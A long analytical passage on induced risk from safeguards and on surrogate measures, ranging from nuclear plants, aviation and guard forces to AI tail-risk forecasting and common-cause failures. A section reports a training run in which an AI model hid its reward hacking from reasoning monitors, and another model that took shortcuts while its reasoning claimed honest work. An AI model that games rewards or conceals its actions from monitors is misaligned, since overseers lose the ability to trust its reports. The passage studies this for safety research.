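Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), give a more direct example of harm. To protect pipes from earthquakes, American plants fitted them with supports and with snubbers, which damp vibration. An inspector told them that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Stiffly held pipes suffer more stress whenever a reactor heats up or cools down. The net gain is therefore a benefit that depends on the very low base rate of earthquakes, minus a harm that builds up in ordinary operation.

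Testing a safeguard can also be dangerous. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators disabled several automatic protections to test whether a slowing turbine could supply emergency power. Nichols and Wildavsky think the effect of an added safeguard depends on how the parts of the system interact, which regulators had not studied enough. They do not conclude that added safeguards usually do harm.

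### The loose plate at Fermi 1

The 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan is a much clearer case of induced risk. The reactor used liquid sodium as its coolant. Lochbaum (2013) recounts in *Meltdown Proof* that late in construction, the builders screwed zirconium plates to a steel cone below the core. If the coolant stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates would help spread the molten fuel so that it could cool.

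Two of the plates came loose, probably because the flowing sodium pushed them off their screws, and one ended up against the underside of the core. In June, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than expected. By August some readings were 40 to 47% above the rest. The workers rearranged the fuel to even out the temperatures, but did not find the cause. On 5 October two assemblies partly melted. Later calculations and experiments indicated that the plate had blocked about 97% of their coolant.

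Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Fermi*, there was no abnormal release to the environment, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. The plates were left out because engineers had decided that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible. If they were right, the base rate of such a loss was zero and the plates could only do harm.

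Fermi 1 proves that a safeguard can cause the accident it is meant to limit. It is weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable, because a loose part blocking a flow is a fairly ordinary fault and the workers had about four months of warning.

### More guards, less security

Engineers often protect a system through redundancy, adding spare parts or people that can do the job if others fail. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the plants less secure, because an added guard might disable the others, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

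The first danger of adding guards is that one of them may be an insider who would help an attacker. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of five has a 0.5% chance of including such a person and a force of 20 has a 2% chance. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes the same problem with aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft needs only one working engine to fly. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

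| Engines | Chance that all fail without an explosion | Chance that at least one explodes | Chance of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine removes almost three quarters of the risk, but the third and fourth add to it. Real engines are far more reliable, but Downer reports that Boeing used similar reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more. He also cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly started nuclear wars.

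Sagan illustrates neglect of duty with a guard who is 75% effective when alone. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards together are 84% effective, five are 56% effective and six are 0% effective.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's result depends on an arbitrary choice. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, six guards are about 91% effective. If the reduction is 5%, they are more than 99% effective. Bunn knew of no public data on the size of the effect. Larger forces may also have advantages that Sagan leaves out. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and one traitor among 20 matters less in a fight than one among five.

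Bunn proposes collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but riskier behaviour alone did not. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are coherent, but not how strong they are at a real plant.

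### Taking more risk when protected

Sagan's third mechanism is better known as risk compensation, in which people act less carefully because something protects them. If a safeguard prevents a fraction e of accidents, and people's changed behaviour multiplies the danger by c, the risk ratio is

c × (1 − e)

If a safeguard prevents half of all accidents, the people it protects would have to double the danger before they were worse off. If it prevents nine in ten, they would have to increase the danger tenfold. Risk compensation can therefore take away much of a safeguard's benefit without causing a net loss.

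The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl found strong evidence that a safeguard can lead people to take more risks when they studied a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and others had ordinary brakes but were otherwise identical. The two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The drivers seem to have offset the whole safety benefit of the brakes by driving less carefully.

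Evidence from American seat belt laws goes against this view. A belt protects only the people in the car, so if belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and no significant evidence of more dangerous driving. One possible reason belts differ from better brakes is that drivers feel the effect of better brakes in everyday driving but need a belt only in a crash.

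### The climber who is certain to fall

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures for AI could make a catastrophe worse even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

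Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

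It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. This optimism has to be strong, because if a later failure would be 100 times worse, the safety measures must leave less than a 1% chance that it ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they can, because every measure relies somewhere on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, unlike destruction. AI might help to improve safety, but it could be disastrous if its power to do harm got ahead even briefly.

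Supporters of mitigation reject the second premise, because we could limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people and equipment, and that repairing damage is harder than causing it. Mitigation may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures would be worthwhile, like handles in the rock that the climber could grab to slow her fall.

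Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Some think a serious failure would teach people how to prevent others. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly. Other holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, a claim Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on.

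The most troublesome form of holism uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be larger, but we should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the attacks on the town and city, and that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions against a later one.

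Suppose that AI failures would kill 10,000 people in one year, 100,000 in the next and a million in the year after. A safeguard that prevents only the first failure would save 10,000 lives, although the first disaster to occur would then be ten times worse. But if the early disaster had even a 1% chance of leading people to prevent the later two, allowing it would save an expected 11,000 lives, more than the 10,000 lost. The same reasoning can favour the safeguard, because working on it might give people a slightly better chance of preventing the later failures. The climber argument therefore holds only if people learn more from a disaster than from the work of preventing one.

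Perrow's history gives some reason to doubt that people would learn from an earlier accident. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, operators at a similar plant in Ohio also cut the flow from the emergency pumps, without damaging the core. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time. An accident that killed ten thousand people would be much harder to ignore than the one in Ohio.

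### False confidence

A safeguard that works most of the time may persuade people that the danger has gone. Perrow gives the example of a large dam above a plain, where many people settle because they have come to think the plain is safe. If the dam stops nine floods in ten but 20 times as much property ends up below it, the expected damage doubles. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues worry that AI which appears safe could attract more funding and so bring a catastrophe sooner.

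False confidence can also affect how people respond in an emergency. Downer recounts that the aviation industry thought it almost impossible for all four engines of an airliner to fail on one flight, so it taught pilots to treat any sign of this as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them and landed.

### What would count against the view

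These cases show that a safeguard can do more harm than good, but not that this is usual, because people found them by looking at accidents and near-accidents, and the accidents that safeguards prevented left no record. ACAS is a counterexample, because EUROCONTROL estimates that it cuts the overall risk of collision about fivefold, even though it is complicated. Perrow could answer that the estimate includes only the interactions its analysts foresaw, but collisions from unforeseen interactions would have to be very common to cancel a benefit of that size.

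No period without accidents can refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually. Perrow made one checkable prediction, that American nuclear plants would have another 16 or so serious accidents or near-accidents within five years. Even a correct prediction would not have shown whether safeguards caused them. A better test would compare otherwise similar plants that had added different numbers of safeguards. Fewer serious failures at the plants that had added more would count against the view.

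The test also needs a measure of coupling that does not depend on the accident record. Some researchers have pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled operations with few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these operations are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and leaves enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. This is plausible, but if critics decide how tightly coupled a system is only after they know it is safe, no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

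Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considers only safeguards that add redundancy. Engineers can often replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or design plugs that fit only the right sockets, and such changes tend to simplify a system. Some safeguards, such as lifeboats, work even if no one foresaw how the accident would start.

This gives engineers a reason to try removing a hazard before adding a device to control it. When they must add a device, the sceptics' cases suggest asking whether the danger is real, whether the device could damage what it protects if it breaks, and how much strain it causes in ordinary operation. The plates at Fermi 1 would have done badly on the first two questions. ACAS would raise concerns too, so a worrying answer is a reason to measure the induced risk, but it isn't enough to reject the safeguard.

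## Whether near misses and small failures can stand in for the accident

Aviation analysts simulate near mid-air collisions because real collisions are too rare to study, and AI developers test a model on thousands of queries to learn what it might do over billions. Both groups measure a surrogate outcome and assume that a safeguard which makes the surrogate rarer also makes the accident rarer. People who trust only observed outcomes reject that assumption, and they can point to the heart drugs in CAST, which suppressed the warning sign but raised the death rate.

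### When a surrogate is valid

Let N be the rate of near misses, p the chance that a near miss turns into an accident, and u the rate of accidents that happen without such a near miss. Then

accident rate = N × p + u

Judging a safeguard by near misses means comparing N with and without it. This gives the right risk ratio if the safeguard leaves p unchanged and u is either zero or changes in the same proportion as N. In other words, the safeguard must affect the accident rate only through the surrogate, and must change both in the same proportion. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a similar condition for medical trials in 1989. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome.

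Suppose there are 100 near misses a year and one in ten becomes an accident. A safeguard cuts the near misses by 60%, to 40, but accidents could fall, stay the same or rise. If one in ten near misses still becomes an accident, the total falls from 10 accidents to 4. If the safeguard stops only mild near misses that would not have become accidents, all 10 accidents still happen, and the share of near misses that become accidents rises to one in four. If it also causes two accidents by some other route, the total rises to 12.

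By convention, aviation analysts assume that one near mid-air collision in ten is a real collision. This fraction cancels out of the risk ratio only if it is the same with and without ACAS. At cruising altitudes a difference would hardly matter, because the estimated ratio there is 1.7%, and it would be only 17% even if every near mid-air collision that remained with ACAS were a real one. Over all altitudes the estimate is 21.5%, and the benefit would disappear if the fraction rose with ACAS from one in ten to almost one in two. That seems unlikely, but analysts have to defend that judgment, because it depends on how aircraft pass each other.

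### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known claim that serious accidents are a fixed share of all accidents comes from factory work. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that causes a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in the same proportion.

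Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody has been able to find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check the ratio. Even with better records, a single ratio would be misleading because a workplace has many kinds of accident, each with its own ratio. For example, a factory might have 1,000 minor hand cuts a year, of which one in 100,000 is fatal, while falls cause 30 minor injuries and one death a year. If better gloves prevented 900 of the cuts, minor injuries would fall by 87%, but expected deaths would fall by less than 1%.

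Heinrich's defenders can reply that later editions of his book described 330 similar accidents to the same person, so he never meant readers to group cuts with falls. This is a fair defence of the idea that small accidents can predict large ones of the same kind. It doesn't justify his numbers, because people who fall off a roof do not escape unhurt nine times in ten.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, shows the danger of relying on the wrong surrogate. The refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate the year before. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken low injury rates for good control of major hazards. Slips and cuts have little to do with whether a tower overflows with flammable liquid. The vent stack involved had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and those releases were a better surrogate.

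### Precursors in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers avoid a fixed ratio by calculating a separate p for each event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do this in 1979. Its analysts take something that went wrong at a real plant, enter it as a fact in a model of the plant, and calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

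Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply. Either of two diesel generators or a steam-driven pump can keep the core cool. Each generator fails on one demand in 50 and the pump on one in 20. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

If one generator was under repair at the time, it rises to 1 in 1,000, and the event is a significant precursor.

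Analysts can use the same calculation to judge a safeguard. Without the pump, the event with one working generator would have had a conditional probability of 1 in 50, so the pump reduced the risk twentyfold. Analysts can repeat this for every event on record. They can also estimate the pump's induced risk from real incidents by adding up the conditional probabilities of events that the pump itself started, for example by switching on when it wasn't needed. Analysts can learn more from these estimates than from a count of near misses, but every step depends on the plant model.

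Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate. The first such study, published in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That was at least thirty times the estimate in a well-known theoretical study of 1975, which was about one in 20,000 reactor-years. A handful of events, including Three Mile Island itself, accounted for most of the new estimate. Reviewers for the nuclear industry thought it was far too high.

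American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. Even at the low end of the 1982 estimate, we would have expected about seven. Either the estimate was too high or the many changes made after Three Mile Island worked, and we can't tell which from the record. We also can't tell whether the present rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years or one in 2,000, since at the higher rate there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no accident.

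The method has been more useful for finding particular dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nothing had leaked through and no alarm had sounded, so the damage would not have appeared in a count of incidents. NRC analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, and found no other precursor above 1 in 1,000 in the following two decades.

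### Forecasting from a model's worst queries

AI developers have an advantage over nuclear engineers because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

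A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 is a kind of near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

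ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues argue for the one called the Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

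ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, because high scores are rare. For the top 1 in n queries the share is 1/n, and its logarithm is −ln n. Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this table of invented numbers, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest come from the line.

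| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Read the other way, the table says that about one query in 100,000 has at least a 1 in 60 chance of producing the behaviour. To forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, Jones and colleagues draw a probability for each query from the measured and extrapolated distribution and calculate

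1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

They tried the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The tests had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average errors, converted to factors.

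| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and off by more than that the other 28%. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a release, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

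Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword. This takes little compute, but the sentence or keyword is itself a stand-in for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

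The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Judging a safeguard with this method would take two forecasts, one with the safeguard and one without. A 50-fold error in each would hide a tenfold improvement unless the two errors were similar enough to cancel. They might differ, because a filter could block the ten worst queries in a small test but miss an unusual kind of query that appears once in a million. The straight line fitted after filtering would then not account for that kind of query.

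### Estimating the probability without a bad example

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to estimate the risk of catastrophe without any bad examples. It worries mainly about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests looking inside the model for the conditions that would produce a catastrophe. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active at once, each was active on one input in 100, and the features were independent, the probability would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling.

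Wu and Hilton tested this idea on three very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The rare event was the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment. They picked events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the events to occur even once in random sampling.

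One approach was importance sampling. The researchers searched for inputs that made the event more likely, sampled mostly from those, and weighted each result to correct for this bias. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in reality counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach needed no example of the event. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives about 4 billion artificial records from 65,000 real ones, and the estimate is the share of the artificial records that would produce the event.

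Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling did better than ARC's methods, as ARC acknowledged. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to keep working on those methods, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a bad input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

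The Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling its central goal in 2025, according to its *Competing with sampling*. The following year it achieved this in a restricted setting, simple networks with random weights, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculated how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's activity change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their method's typical error was under 30% with as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. Random sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

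These networks were untrained. Wu and colleagues expect estimation to be much harder for trained networks, and probably to require information about how training shaped them. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates, also on random networks.

Other researchers have gone back to sampling, but in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. They find the most extreme tenth of the results, sample near those, and repeat. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models give extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. The method worked on commercial models whose internals they could not see. But their queries came from an artificial source, and they warn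 readers not to treat the results as rates in real use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied the staged method to a model's internal activity. On two of three small models, the staged method did better than recombining records when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombining could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is cautious when deciding whether to release a model, but not when deciding whether a safeguard is worth its side effects, because too high a base rate makes any safeguard look better than it is.

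### When training acts on the surrogate

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. The estimator has to be adversarially robust, meaning that training cannot lower the estimate without lowering the real rate. An accident at Google shows why this robustness is needed.

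Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%. Over the same run, the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

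Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

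Anyone judging the penalty by how often the model used those terms would have calculated a ratio of 0.39 and concluded that it was working well. The ratio calculated from the solutions themselves was 1.26. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty acted directly on the surrogate, so the surrogate improved while the problem got worse and became harder to see. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

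A similar effect may occur without a direct penalty on shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

Pressure to improve a surrogate measure also changes how people behave. A manager who earns a bonus for a low injury rate can prevent injuries or discourage workers from reporting them, and discouraging reports is often easier.

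### What would settle it for a given safeguard

The most direct test is to check the forecast against a slightly more severe event that is still common enough to count. An AI developer could use 1,000 queries to forecast the rate of harmful answers with and without a filter, then run 100,000 queries each way to measure it. If the forecast ratio between the two rates matched the observed ratio for several different filters, the developer would have good reason to trust the forecast for the next filter of that kind. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare a drug's effect on a surrogate measure with its effect on deaths across many trials.

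The severity of the remaining near misses helps show whether p, the chance that a near miss becomes an accident, has changed. If a safeguard halves the number of near misses and the rest are no worse than before, p has probably not changed. If the remaining near misses are mostly severe ones, it has risen. Accidents that the near-miss count cannot capture need their own count. For example, when analysts measure ACAS by near mid-air collisions, they need to count crashes into the ground separately. Whoever runs the safeguard should also keep at least one measure that nobody is training a model or paying a manager to improve. Google could detect its problem because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning.

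None of this can confirm p at the final step, because that would require data on the accidents themselves. How much this matters depends on how large an error in p it would take to change the decision. If near misses fall to a fifth of their previous number, p would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit, provided that every accident begins as a near miss. If they fall by only a tenth, an 11% rise in p is enough, and no available evidence could rule out a rise that small.

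When accidents are too rare to count, people have to rely on understanding how a near miss becomes an accident. In aviation they understand this well, because whether two aircraft 100 feet apart collide depends on their size and paths. Nobody has a comparable account of how a harmful answer from an AI model leads to an attack, because that depends on what the person who receives it does next.

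## Whether the safeguard fails independently of the hazard

In the example of a reactor that loses its outside power, the risk was calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of two generators and a pump. This is correct only if the three fail independently. If one flood could stop both generators, the true risk is higher, possibly much higher.

Suppose two protections each fail once in 1,000 demands, and an accident happens only if both fail. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose 5% of each protection's failures have a cause that also disables the other. These shared failures happen on 0.05 × 1/1,000 of demands, or 1 in 20,000. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so the pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent. Adding a third protection that is disabled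 by the same causes would barely help.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several protections together, or both triggers the hazard and disables its safeguard. The cause can be social, as in Sagan's example of guards who leave the work to each other. Engineers write β (beta) for the share of a device's failures that come from a shared cause.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggest values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. At 15%, the pair in the example would fail about once in 6,600 demands. For certain kinds of equipment, some installations had no shared failures and others had a great many, so an average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

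### The silent transponder over Brazil

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet were flying towards each other at 37,000 feet over the Amazon. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting almost an hour earlier, and its crew had not noticed. Controllers rely on the transponder for an aircraft's altitude, and they believed the jet was at 36,000 feet, as its flight plan specified. The 737's ACAS could not detect an aircraft whose transponder was not transmitting, and the jet's own ACAS could not work without its transponder, so neither crew received a warning. The aircraft collided, killing all 154 people on the 737. The business jet was damaged but landed.

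The silent transponder left ACAS unable to act and made the controllers less likely to notice that the two aircraft were at the same altitude, though it had not put them there. Suppose that a transponder is silent for one flight hour in 10,000, and that a collision course is 100 times as likely during those hours. About 1% of collision courses then involve a silent transponder, and ACAS can prevent none of them. An analyst who assumed independence would put the share at 1 in 10,000 and underestimate this part of the unresolved risk by a factor of 100. The analyst needs to know how often the safeguard is out of action when the hazard arises, which can differ greatly from how often it is out of action in general.

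### Missed and false activations

A second device makes missed demands rarer but can make false activations more common. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of two safety valves in one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also stop it by closing for no reason. A common compromise is to install three devices and act only when two agree, so that one faulty device can't block or trigger the action by itself.

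Let p be the average probability that one device fails on demand, s the rate at which it activates falsely, and D the time needed to repair it after a false signal. The formulas below combine Ye's with those in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025), which are written in terms of a single device's failure probability.

| Arrangement | Probability of missing a demand | Rate of false activations |
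|---|---|---|
| One device | p | s |
| Two devices, either can act | (4/3)(1 − β)²p² + βp | 2s |
| Three devices, two must agree | 4(1 − β)²p² + βp | 6(1 − β)²s²D + βs |

The factor of 4/3 arises because hidden faults accumulate until the next test, so two devices tested at the same time are most likely to be faulty together late in the interval. Three devices form three such pairs, and 3 × 4/3 = 4. The factor of 6 arises because any of the three devices can give the first false signal, and either of the other two can give the second before anyone repairs the first.

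Suppose each device misses one demand in 1,000 and activates falsely once in 10 years. Repairs take three days, and β is 5%. A real emergency arises once a century and would cause an accident without protection. One false activation in 10,000 also causes an accident, perhaps during the restart. The table gives accidents per million years of operation. Without protection, there would be 10,000.

| Arrangement | Missed demands | False activations | Unresolved accidents | Induced accidents | Total |
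|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 years | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Two, either can act | 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 5 years | 0.51 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Three, two must agree | 1 in 18,700 | 1 in 184 years | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

The second device almost eliminates unresolved risk but doubles induced risk, so the plant is slightly worse off than with one device. An engineer who calculated only the probability of failure on demand would have called the second device a nearly twentyfold improvement. Ye finds that safety engineers often focus on that probability and neglect false activations. Frequent false activations can also lead operators to distrust a device and switch it off, which would add missed demands that the table does not include.

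Almost all the risk that remains with three devices comes from shared failures. If β were zero, the total would be 0.09 instead of 1.08, and if β were 15%, it would be 3.1. Ye notes that β may differ between missed and false activations. The formulas use the same common-cause term for two devices as for three, although a cause that disables any two of the three defeats the vote. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore adds a factor that depends on the voting arrangement.

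### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program contain the same faults, so computer scientists in the 1970s proposed having separate teams write programs from the same specification and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. They expected the teams to make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further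 cases and compared their output with that of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 cases with at least two failures, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

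The students made similar mistakes without communicating. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but didn't handle one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

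Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They also pointed out that a later UCLA study had counted identical faults, while a vote fails whenever most versions are wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, conducted by a team that included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. A better process might still make shared failures rarer, but neither side had compared two processes on the same problem.

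Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by much less than it would have if the program versions had failed independently. Single versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 cases, and groups of three failed 4 times in 100,000, an improvement of about seventeenfold. Based on the failure counts of the individual versions, independence would have implied an improvement of more than 600-fold. Anyone who relied on a failure rate calculated by assuming independence would have been badly misled.

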